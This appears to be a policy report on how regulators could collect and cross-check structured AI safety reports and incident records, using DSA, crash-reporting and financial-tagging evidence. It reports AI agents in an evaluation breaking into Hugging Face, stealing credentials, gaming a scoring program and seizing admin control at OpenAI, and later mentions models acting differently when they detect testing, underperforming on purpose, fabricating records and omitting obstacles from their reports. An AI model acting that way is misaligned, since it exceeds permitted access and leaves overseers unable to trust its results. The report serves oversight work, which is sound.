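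The start of the incident is equally hard to reduce to one date. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, beginning on 9 July. OpenAI dates the agents' internet access to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. All three dates can be right, but the state forms require only "the date" of the incident, so software comparing two completed forms would flag a false conflict.

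OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through details that appeared in both. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's server (its name on the network).

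Shared credentials, a shared server and a shared storage account are together more convincing evidence of a single attacker than shared credentials alone. Two unrelated attackers can find the same leaked credential, and the agents had found 14 working credentials in a public dataset. Unrelated attackers are much less likely to also share a server and a storage account.

Structured incident records could let software find such matches. Companies would not want to send working credentials to a government database, but they could send a *hash* of each one, which is a string of characters calculated from the credential. The same credential always gives the same hash, and nobody can realistically work out a long random credential from its hash. An agency could search for identical hashes without learning the credentials.

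This might not have saved much time, though. OpenAI found the stolen credentials on 20 July and connected the cases the same day. An agency could have connected them on 16 July only if it already had an OpenAI record of the 5 July compromise that included the server's hostname, and if Hugging Face had found that hostname in its own logs by then. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had.

If all of that had been in place, the extra days could have mattered, because OpenAI's agents were still running after the attack on Hugging Face was over. On 19 July they gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure before staff stopped the evaluation. If OpenAI had known on 16 July what its agents had done to Hugging Face, it would have had a strong reason to stop them sooner.

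A less exact match might also have helped. Hugging Face had noticed on 16 July that the attacker seemed to use a harness for security research. An agency with the dates of developers' cyber evaluations on file could have listed those running during the attack and called each company. An overlap in dates would have proved nothing by itself, but the list would have been short, since there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a 20 July entry in its incident database, attributed the breach only to "an autonomous AI agent". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gave a similar description the same day.

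The state laws probably would not have produced both records. The breach is not known to have injured anyone, so it would be reportable only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it did not. The laws also require reports only from frontier developers, not from the companies their models attack. Hugging Face could have used California's portal, which accepts reports from the public, but an agency that wants to compare such records regularly would have to ask affected companies for the same fields.

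The two accounts may differ because each company saw only part of the event. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, reported that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. Both accounts could be true of different agents or different stages. Hugging Face could study what the agents did on its systems, while the outside investigators could also examine how the agents had worked together at OpenAI.

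Agreement between the two companies' accounts needs the same care. Forlini reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July, so the timeline is not fully independent confirmation of OpenAI's version. The matching details of 20 July are better evidence because each company had found them separately. A regulator who wants an independent check should collect each company's first records before the two companies start working on a joint account.

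## Can outliers be found among a dozen developers?

Cross-checks can't show whether 40 hours of outside testing is unusually little. The SEC handles such questions by comparing each company with its industry, but with perhaps a dozen frontier developers, arithmetic would limit what an agency could learn this way, however good its data were.

### A ceiling on how unusual a developer can look

A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. Suppose eight developers report these hours of outside testing:

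40, 42, 44, 45, 46, 48, 50, 400

The last figure is almost nine times the average of the others. But it pulls the average of all eight up to 89.4 hours and the standard deviation up to 125.6. That puts it (400 − 89.4) / 125.6 = 2.47 standard deviations from the average, so the rule does not flag it. A figure of 4,000 hours would also be 2.47 standard deviations from the average.

In a group of n, no value can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. The extreme case is one developer reporting x while all the others report zero. The mean is then x/n, so x lies x(n − 1)/n above it. The standard deviation is x/√n. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives (n − 1)/√n, whatever the size of x.

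| Number of developers | Largest possible distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 2.85 |
| 11 | 3.02 |
| 12 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 9.90 |

A three-standard-deviation rule can't flag anyone in a group of ten or fewer. With 12 developers, it can flag one only if its value is at least about 9.5 standard deviations from the average of the other 11, where both the average and the standard deviation are calculated from those 11.

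The unusual developer's own figure is included in the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. The agency can avoid this problem by comparing each developer only with the others. The other seven in the example average 45 hours with a standard deviation of 3.4, so 400 hours is about 104 standard deviations from their mean.

This remedy fails if two developers are unusual in the same way. Suppose a second developer had reported 400 hours instead of 50. Each 400 would be in the other's comparison group, and so would be only 2.3 standard deviations from the average of the other seven figures. Using the median works better. The median of the eight figures would be 45.5 hours, and half of the developers would be within 3 hours of it, so both 400s would stand out.

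Small groups also produce more false alarms, because seven developers give only a rough idea of the normal spread. If honest figures followed a bell curve and the agency knew its exact mean and standard deviation, the three-standard-deviation rule would wrongly flag about 0.3% of them. If the agency had to estimate both from seven other developers, the rate would be about 3%. On a form with 20 numerical items, that would produce about five false flags each time eight developers file.

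The agency also can't use a formula to determine whether the majority is right. The developer with 400 hours of testing may have a more dangerous model, and the seven with about 45 hours may all be testing too little.

### Eight platforms and 630 million records

The European Union already collects data in fixed fields from a few very large technology companies. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must submit each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, with the reasons, to a public database. They also publish reports with totals for the same activity, so anyone can compare the two.

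Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared the eight largest social media platforms using all 353 million records from the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Its report attributed 74% of its actions against accounts to automated systems, but all of its database records were marked as involving no automation. X also recorded every decision as taken on the day the content appeared, which is hard to believe if the work was done by hand. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals were automatic, but the share in its database records was 95% for a partly overlapping period.

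Some of the contradictions came from differing definitions. Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of full automation but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, perhaps because they counted staff who check the system's accuracy as human involvement. Snapchat credited a few hundred records to "trusted flaggers" before the EU had appointed any. The DSA uses that term for officially appointed organisations that report illegal content, but Snapchat also ran its own programme with the same name.

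The form caused other problems. It had no option for action against an account rather than a post, so many platforms chose "other" and typed in a description. None of the eight filled in the optional field for the language of the content, although most probably detect it automatically.

The European Commission responded with a stricter format. Platforms' earlier reports had varied widely in layout and in how companies understood the categories, according to its *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. From July 2025, platforms had to collect data for a common template, and they published the first reports in early 2026. The template is machine-readable and uses the same categories as the database. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to check the reports and the database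 against each other "at scale".

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, ran that check on the second half of 2025, when the same eight platforms filed 630 million records. All eight still had inconsistencies. The table's two columns, which should match, show actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms.

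| Platform | Records in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube (other content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

The common template did not even guarantee a common format. YouTube gave a link to a PDF where it should have entered its user numbers. TikTok used country codes for several languages, such as Ireland's code for Irish. Trujillo and colleagues recommend testing each report with software before publication. This would catch such errors but would not settle what "automated" means.

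These eight platforms show how a comparison with peers can flag the wrong company. Pinterest filed about 2 database records per monthly user and X filed 0.0034. The average for the eight is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.70, so X looks ordinary at only 0.7 standard deviations below the average. Pinterest is 4.5 standard deviations above the average of the other seven. Yet the totals in Pinterest's report and in the database differ by less than 10%, while X's report lists nearly 21 million actions that are missing from the database.

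X's report was much better than its database records, so Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare them. Outsiders can't find an action that a platform left out of both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) therefore proposes also comparing both sources with the platforms' internal data.

Researchers have been publishing the database's contradictions since 2023, but enforcement has so far concentrated on other matters. The first fine for a very large platform under the DSA was €120 million for X. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) attributes the fine to three violations: misleading blue checkmarks, an inaccessible archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers. When the Commission opened a case against Meta in 2024, it listed the duty to file database records among the rules that Meta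 might have broken (EU Reporter, *Commission moves against Meta over possible breaches of Digital Services Act*). But the binding commitments it later accepted from Meta concern how users report illegal content and challenge decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

### Crashes without miles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. It does not require them to report how far all their vehicles drove, so regulators cannot calculate crash rates from these reports alone.

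Suppose one company reports 60 crashes and another reports 12, but the first company's cars drove 30 million miles and the second's drove 2 million. The first company has the safer record, with 2 crashes per million miles compared with 6 for the second, even though it reported five times as many crashes.

Adjusting for miles driven makes companies' crash counts only partly comparable, because a million miles on motorways carry different risks from a million in city traffic. Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. If a car automatically sends data to its manufacturer after an impact, the manufacturer will know about minor crashes that a competitor hears about only when a customer complains.

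AI incidents have the same difficulty. A developer with many reports may be less safe, more widely used or more candid. Suppose Tarn AI, the invented developer, has an equally invented rival called Corvane, and both sell agents that carry out tasks for customers:

| In one year | Tarn | Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out | 500 million | 50 million |
| Incidents that happen | 50 | 25 |
| Share that the developer notices and reports | 60% | 20% |
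| Reports filed | 30 | 5 |
| Reports per 100 million tasks | 6 | 10 |
| Incidents per 100 million tasks | 10 | 50 |

The agency sees only the reports. Tarn files six times as many as Corvane, although its agents cause a fifth as many incidents per task. Dividing each developer's reports by its number of tasks ranks the two correctly, but it makes Corvane's incident rate look less than twice Tarn's when it is five times as high.

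To correct for candour, the agency needs incidents that others found. Suppose affected companies and members of the public discover ten incidents at each developer. If Tarn had already reported six of its ten and Corvane two, the agency could estimate that they report 60% and 20% of their incidents. These estimates would be rough, with only ten cases each, and probably too high, because outsiders tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents as the developer.

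The right denominator depends on the kind of incident:

| Incident | Denominator that would help |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot gives dangerous instructions | Conversations on that subject |
| An agent acts outside its permitted area | Hours of agent work with access to tools or the internet |
| Someone steals model weights | People and systems with access to the weights |
| A model deceives its developer | Internal runs that the developer monitored |

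User numbers would be useless for many of the incidents that matter most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI's number of customers didn't affect the risk. For all four kinds of incident, the agency would also want to know what share of the activity the developer monitors, since a developer that doesn't monitor any won't find incidents to report. None of the three state laws requires these figures in an incident report.

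Dividing an inaccurate count by the number of users doesn't correct it. Pinterest took about 600 times as many moderation actions per user as LinkedIn according to the database, but about 30 times as many according to the companies' own reports.

Critical safety incidents, as the state laws define them, are probably also too rare for their rates to show reliably which developers are less safe. If two equally safe developers with equal use have two incidents between them, there is a 50% chance that both happened at one company. An official would do better to investigate each incident than to rank developers by their totals.

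### Twelve safety frameworks scored by hand

Frameworks are written in prose, so someone has to turn the text into codes before comparing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The seven-step scale runs from 0% if the framework does not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary treatment. A promise that a company "may consider" something scores lower than a firm commitment.

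Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions about just over 100 pages of frameworks.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. None of these scores is an outlier. The average is 19% and the standard deviation is 8 points, so Anthropic is 1.8 standard deviations above the average and Cohere is 1.4 below it.

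Single criteria are more informative. One is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. If the other eight scored zero, Anthropic is only 2.8 standard deviations above the average, just under the usual threshold. If the rule had flagged Anthropic, the agency would have been investigating the one company that described the role in detail.

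Most of the companies describe no such role, which is the more useful finding. Stelling and colleagues could see this because they measured the frameworks against a fixed standard rather than against each other. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores aren't simply due to an impossible standard.

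The standard and the scoring both involve judgement. One reader may consider a passage "partially addressed" (25%) and another "moderately addressed" (50%). SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so a reader can check whether G42 got favourable treatment.

Scores also depend on what the scorers read. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks and put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and includes test results, governance and the companies' answers to a survey. Its seven reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead, with 2.01 to Meta's 1.32 on a scale up to 4.3. The frameworks changed between the two assessments, but the rankings probably differ mainly because a company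 can make firm promises without doing much testing, or do the testing and promise little. An agency should therefore store the separate codes as well as the total.

### A developer's own past

When there are too few developers to compare with each other, an agency can compare each one with its own earlier documents. Coded fields make this fairly simple for frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Software that compared the two versions would have flagged the deletion without statistics or data from other companies.

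Comparing a developer's numbers with its own past numbers works best when there are many of them. In the DSA database, Trujillo and colleagues could easily see that Pinterest sent nothing for 16 days in October 2025 and that X sent nothing on 52 days of the half-year. But a developer that files a risk summary every three months produces only four data points a year for each metric. After two years the agency has eight, and the ceiling of 2.47 standard deviations applies again. Most figures should also change as models improve, so a developer whose results never changed would be unusual.

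Changes in measurement can look like changes in behaviour. Pinterest's rate rose fourfold, from about 0.5 records per user in the first audit to about 2 in the second, which Trujillo and colleagues call a "striking increment". Much of the rise comes from how the two audits counted. The first covered 100 days and the second covered 184, which accounts for a factor of 1.84. The reported number of users fell from 124 million to 85 million, even though the first figure included only people who had logged in, and this accounts for a further factor of 1.47. That leaves an increase of about 50% in records per user per day, which may still need explaining.

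Comparing a developer's reports with its earlier ones also won't expose bad reporting if it has always reported badly. X marked its decisions as same-day and unautomated in 2023 and still did so in 2025, so its later records look normal beside its earlier ones.

### Limits set in advance

The agency can also decide what values are plausible before anyone files. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues set a generous upper limit by adding the country's 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists to its population, and YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times that limit. One filing and some public statistics were enough to show that the number could not be a count of separate users.

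Training compute has a similar physical limit. Suppose Tarn reports training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the maximum is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds, or about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Tarn's figure is nearly four times what its chips could do, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

Such limits catch only impossible values. Experts would have to agree on a sensible minimum number of hours of outside testing for each kind of risk, and revise it often. An unusual developer might also have a good reason to fall below it. Even so, a published minimum has an advantage over a comparison with peers, because it does not drop when every developer tests less.

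### Records of single test items

The most promising way to get more data is to collect the result of every question or task in a test. There may be only a dozen developers, but one that runs 20 tests with 500 questions each has 10,000 results. The DSA similarly collects individual content moderation decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that earlier reports mostly gave totals for six months or more. Those totals could not have revealed that X dated every decision to the day the content appeared.

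Item records can show that two testers got different results even when their scores match. Suppose Tarn and an outside tester give the same model the same 200 questions and both report 60%. The item records show 40 questions that only Tarn's run got right and another 40 that only the outside tester's run got right, so the runs disagree on 80. If the runs were unrelated, they would be expected to disagree on about 96 (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 200). Two runs of one model with the same settings should normally disagree on far fewer than 80, so the official should ask whether both testers had the same version.

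The agency can also check whether a model fails the exercises that other models find hard. If Tarn's model solves hard exercises but fails easy ones that other developers' models nearly always solve, the grading may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. The agency needs only a few other models for this check, because the comparison draws on hundreds of exercises.

A report can add many rows of results without adding much evidence. Tarn made 400 attempts at 40 exercises in its cyber evaluation, but a model that fails an exercise once is likely to fail it again, so the width of the confidence interval should depend mainly on the number of exercises. Even thousands of results from one developer's tests can't show whether its model is more dangerous than one that took different tests.

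Developers will object to handing over questions that could leak, especially questions about weapons, but the agency does not need the questions for most of these checks. Each record could contain the result, the date, the model version and a code for the question. The outside tester would have to use the same codes, and an independent body with access to the questions could confirm that the codes match.

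## Do language models make tagging unnecessary?

An agency could have a language model extract every date, score and threshold from each safety report and enter them in defined fields, instead of asking developers to do it. If this worked well enough, the agency would need neither tags nor a taxonomy.

### The case for leaving reports as prose

If the agency used a language model to read safety reports, developers would have nothing extra to file. The agency could start with reports that are already public, including those from companies that would never tag theirs voluntarily. When a harder virology test replaced an old one, staff would change a line in their instructions to the model instead of amending an official list. A language model can also work through a developer's arguments, which don't fit in a number field.

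Processing reports with language models costs very little. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) spent roughly $1 to $5 per model to check 108 sets of financial statements, or about 1 to 5 cents a set. With perhaps a dozen developers to supervise, an agency could run every report through several models and still have someone compare each extracted figure with the page it came from. The SEC, with more than 7,400 companies, could not do that.

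Models can also be more accurate than people. The University of St.Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind when searching* describes a test of eleven models on 2,878 questions about 480 annual reports, none of which had been in the models' training data. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 91.6% correctly, compared with 82.8% for people.

### What a tag adds

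With a tag, the developer itself states what a figure means. Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn AI, reports a cyber score of 55% in a table and 58% forty pages later. Without tags, a language model has to infer whether both scores belong to the same version of Tarn's model. If it gets this wrong and an official alleges a contradiction, Tarn can answer that the agency's software misread the report. Tarn could not say that if it had tagged both scores with the same model version, test and settings.

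Ramanan (2024) makes this argument for company accounts in *Why Structured Data and Definitions Vastly Outperform Unstructured PDFs in LLM Analysis*, describing tagged data as "bearing the company's judgment and management accountability". She works for XBRL International, which promotes the standard, but her point is good. Tarn is legally responsible for its prose too, since the state laws forbid false statements in any format, so the tag mainly prevents a dispute about what Tarn stated.

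Misreadings also accumulate when an agency compares reports. Suppose a model extracts 15 fields from each of two reports that agree completely, and gets each field right 91.6% of the time. Both copies of a field will be right only about 84% of the time (0.916²), so the agency should expect two or three false contradictions. An official could rule these out in a few minutes by checking the pages, but she would have more trouble finding a real contradiction if the model misread one figure and made the two reports appear to agree.

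### The same accounts in three formats

Marcelo Farr, Ariel Markelevich and two colleagues tested how much the format matters. They took a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and asked a language model for 26 items, such as total assets and current income tax expense. They gave the model the accounts as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or XBRL. The error rates come from summaries by Markelevich (2025), on the XBRL US website, and by Lugo, in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*.

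| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Items in the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Items in the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Errors of scale | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

Scale errors almost disappear with XBRL, because the model no longer has to find the words "in millions" elsewhere on the page. If the rates for scale errors are shares of all answers, as the totals suggest, other errors come to 10.1% for plain text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL. Nearly all of XBRL's overall advantage therefore came from fewer scale errors.

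AI safety reports may benefit less from tagging, because most of their figures are dates, counts and percentages, which don't carry a label such as "in millions" that a model could overlook. The results for the notes to company accounts are more encouraging, because the error rate there fell by about three-quarters. Details such as the number of attempts at a test tend to be buried in safety reports, much as tax details are in those notes.

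The study is also evidence against treating a PDF as "machine-readable" in Illinois just because a language model can read it. A model that gets more than one figure in six wrong would not meet the federal requirement that no meaning be lost, though Illinois has not adopted that requirement.

In a June 2026 report, SEC staff cite the study as evidence that structured data lowers language models' error rates. Their other source is an article by Ramanan, which is much weaker evidence. She gave ChatGPT the lists of sums from 350 tagged European reports, and it counted 62 ways of calculating gross profit, one of which included the value of crypto assets. She then gave it one annual report as a PDF. ChatGPT answered a question about gross profit from general knowledge and picked figures for net profit that did not add up. Ramanan gives no error rates, and the comparison is uneven because ChatGPT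 received prepared data in the first case and a whole document in the second.

A smaller trial used the same questions for every format. Tesseract Academy's *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?* describes a self-funded pilot from July 2026 with three British companies, three formats and 21 tasks, for a total of 189 answers. XBRL had the highest accuracy in extracting figures, at 88.9%, but it was not the best at everything, and giving the model all the tagged facts used 2.9 times as many tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge). The correct answers also came from the tagged data, which may have favoured XBRL.

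A language model can still choose the wrong tag. In an example from an XBRL International article, one question about companies whose revenue had increased produced five different results, because the taxonomy has several items for revenue and the model guessed which to use. An ordinary program that looks up one item by name gives the same answer every time. Tests that give a language model both tagged and untagged reports therefore leave out one of the main advantages of tags, which is that simple comparisons don't need a language model.

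### Can a model choose the tags?

If models could tag reports reliably, the agency could tag them itself. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 general and financial language models on 142 annual reports. Each model first had to find the figures that needed tags. A search program then picked 200 candidate tags for each figure from the 17,688 items in the American taxonomy, and the model chose one.

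DeepSeek-V3 found 84% of the figures, but only 59% of what it extracted was correct. It chose the right tag only 18.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4o. The search caused much of the problem, because its 200 candidates included the right tag only about a third of the time. Figures in tables were especially difficult. Three models were also asked to tag figures directly from the full taxonomy, without the search, and got none right.

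An AI safety schema would be far easier to tag with. The example record for Tarn's cyber evaluation has 15 fields, and all their definitions would fit on a page or two that the model could read. The low scores in *FinTagging* are therefore a reason to avoid a very large taxonomy more than a reason to avoid automatic tagging.

Those models are also old, and even newer papers may use old models. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used ChatGPT-3.5 to make the final choice of tag. More recent models can do more with tagged documents. In a demonstration by XBRL US (March 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 failed to get a company's tax data through the SEC's data services, so it found and read the tags in the filing instead. This took significant processing, and the demonstration, by an organisation that promotes XBRL, does not give an error rate.

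Newer models have not always done better. Lugo reports that a newer version of Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML, when Markelevich's team repeated their analysis.

### Listing contradictions

The sceptic also expects a model to find conflicting statements. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real XBRL filings with 13 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to find unsuitable tags, classify faulty relationships between items and recalculate reported values. Accuracy dropped by as much as 60% to 90% when they had to reason across the linked files that make up a filing. Many of the errors were of kinds that XBRL US's free validation rules already catch, such as wrongly negative values.

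Panda's test from May 2026 includes newer models. He built simplified financial statements for 43 large American companies from their XBRL data, then changed one number by between 0.5% and 20% to create versions with an error. The main comparison used 43 clean statements and 62 with an error that was in principle detectable. Every model received the same checklist of relationships to test.

| System | Errors detected | Clean statements wrongly flagged |
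|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Most of these false alarms did not come from bad arithmetic. GPT-4.1, for example, correctly added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported a contradiction because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out Cisco's other current assets.

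The checklist probably encouraged this mistake, because it listed simple sums with no warning that some components might be missing. A better prompt might greatly reduce the false alarms, so the results are a poor guide to which model is best. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstates its ability, because some of the altered figures had stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise in whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the model found only 79% of the errors, though it still raised no false alarms.

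Fixed rules had a related weakness. Panda's 15 rules never flagged a clean statement because he had chosen sums that always held in his data. When he expanded the set to 30, the rules caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. With a full XBRL filing, nobody has to guess which sums should hold, because the filing includes the company's own list of them.

Safety reports contain incomplete lists too. If Tarn writes that five outside groups tested its model and then describes the work of three, a language model might wrongly report a contradiction. A field marking each list as complete or incomplete would remove the ambiguity.

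The newest models named in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released stronger ones since. An agency should therefore test current models on its own documents. It could plant a few contradictions in copies of real safety reports, leave other copies unchanged, and count the contradictions a model misses and the false alarms it raises.

### Extraction from AI evaluations

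Researchers already use language models to fill in records about AI tests. Reuel and colleagues take the benchmark descriptions in Evaluation Cards from a system called Auto-BenchmarkCards. It collects material from catalogues, Hugging Face pages and papers, uses a language model to turn it into a standard card, and then checks the card for factual consistency. Evaluation Cards display the result without changing it, so any mistake that gets past the check reaches the reader. A correct description can also be attached to the wrong test, because the separate software that matches benchmark names makes mistakes too.

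Reuel and colleagues use extraction because, they argue, making evaluators fill in new forms repeats work already done for model reports, and few people have taken up such forms. This supports the sceptic, at least for voluntary reporting.

But a language model cannot extract information that nobody published. The typical benchmark in the audit had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. An empty field may mean that the information doesn't exist, that someone withheld it or that the software missed it. If developers have to fill in the fields themselves, regulators can require them to choose between "not measured" and "withheld", and can ask about either answer.

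Judgements will be harder to extract than descriptions. An agency could measure how well a model makes judgements by comparing its scores with those of human scorers. SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, for example, provides 780 such scores. The agency should also test the model on some new frameworks, because the model may have seen the published scores in training.

### A draft by a model, confirmed by the developer

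A mixed design would keep most of the savings. Tarn would write its report as usual, and a language model would propose an entry for each field with a link to the sentence it came from. An employee would correct or confirm each entry. Tarn would then file the record as its own statement, so it could no longer blame the agency's software for a misreading.

There is some evidence that having software suggest tags saves work. Wang, Qian and colleagues cite an earlier study, FNXL, in which software ranked the most likely tags for each figure. The study concluded that these suggestions could substantially reduce manual effort while people still largely agreed on the right tag.

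The danger is that the employee confirms every entry without checking it. Suppose Tarn reports 20 tests with 15 fields each, and the language model gets 91.6% of the 300 entries right. That leaves about 25 errors. Tarn would file about five of them if the employee catches 80%, and about 20 if she catches only 20%. She may also check more carefully for errors that make the tested model seem dangerous than for those that make it seem safe.

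Tarn could measure her attention by planting ten errors in the draft and removing any she misses before filing. If she catches only four, someone else should recheck the record. The form could leave the most important fields blank, such as the model version, the danger threshold and the outcome, so that she has to look up the answers.

A shared drafting tool could also put the same error in every filing. This would happen if it always entered a model's announcement date instead of its release date and every developer accepted the draft. An agency that supplied such a tool would need to check a random sample of entries by hand.

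### Whose model reads the report?

An agency would have a conflict of interest if it used OpenAI's model to look for problems in OpenAI's safety report. The model might treat its own developer's claims more favourably, even if nobody intended it to. Staff could test for this by swapping the company names in two reports and checking whether the model flags different passages.

Even an impartial model can be a weak check if the developer has the same one. Tarn could run its draft report through the model repeatedly and reword passages until the model flagged nothing. That would be useful if Tarn corrected real contradictions, but the rewording could also just make them harder for the model to find.

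If an agency used a rival's model, the rival would be helping to judge a competitor, and the agency might have to send confidential risk summaries to the rival's servers. The agency could avoid both problems by running a model with freely available weights on its own computers, but it might have to accept lower accuracy. In Panda's test, Gemma 3 27B, one such model, missed half the errors.

Using a second model to check the first may not catch its mistakes either. Seven models in the same test, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and MiniMax, gave identical answers on all 105 statements because they flagged every one. Before relying on agreement between models, an agency would need to check that they make different mistakes. For simple comparisons, it can avoid this problem with tags and fixed rules.

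## What could developers still hide or distort?

Software can compare only what developers enter, and a developer may want its model to look safer than it is. The developer could mislead an agency in four ways, illustrated here with the hacking test by the invented company Tarn AI. The test has 40 exercises, and Tarn treats a score of 60% or more as dangerous.

| Failure | How it could happen at Tarn | What software could detect |
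|---|---|---|
| Omitted item | Tarn does not mention that the model's safeguards were on and blocked 14 attempts | An empty field, if the form has one for safeguards |
| Favourable choice among true results | Tarn runs the test five times and reports the lowest score | A mismatch with a test plan, if Tarn filed one in advance |
| False figure that fits all the others | The model solves 26 exercises and Tarn reports 22 | Nothing, unless the agency has the logs or an outside result |
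| True figure from a test that missed the risk | The practice computers are much simpler than real company networks | Nothing in the filing itself |

### Omissions and favourable choices

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether it behaved better or worse than it otherwise would have. A person had to find this gap, but software would have found it if the card had a required field for the effect. Someone would first have had to think of adding that field, though, and none of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting checklist from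 2025, covers this subject.

Favourable choices are harder to find because every entry is true. Suppose Tarn's model can really solve 65% of exercises like those in the test. On a test of 40 exercises, it has about a 20% chance of scoring below 60%. If Tarn runs the test five times, each with a fresh set of exercises, the chance of at least one score below 60% rises to about 68%. Tarn can report only that score, with the correct date, settings and confidence interval.

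STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, describes a similar problem in real reports. Some developers give results only for models with safeguards already applied, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. In ordinary capability tests, companies have tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark or compared their model with a competitor's outdated scores.

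An agency could ask developers to file a list of planned tests and the number of runs before they start testing. Social scientists do something similar when they register a study in advance. Software could then flag a planned run that is missing from the report, but it could not detect a run that the developer had tried privately before filing the plan.

### False figures and tests that miss the risk

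If Tarn changes 26 solved exercises to 22, it only has to recalculate the percentage and confidence interval to match. "Below threshold" is then the correct outcome for the false score, so the record passes every validation rule, as Harrow's fictitious sales did.

A false figure can also get into a report without any employee lying, because developers increasingly use AI models to do technical work and describe the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that the company's audits caught models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

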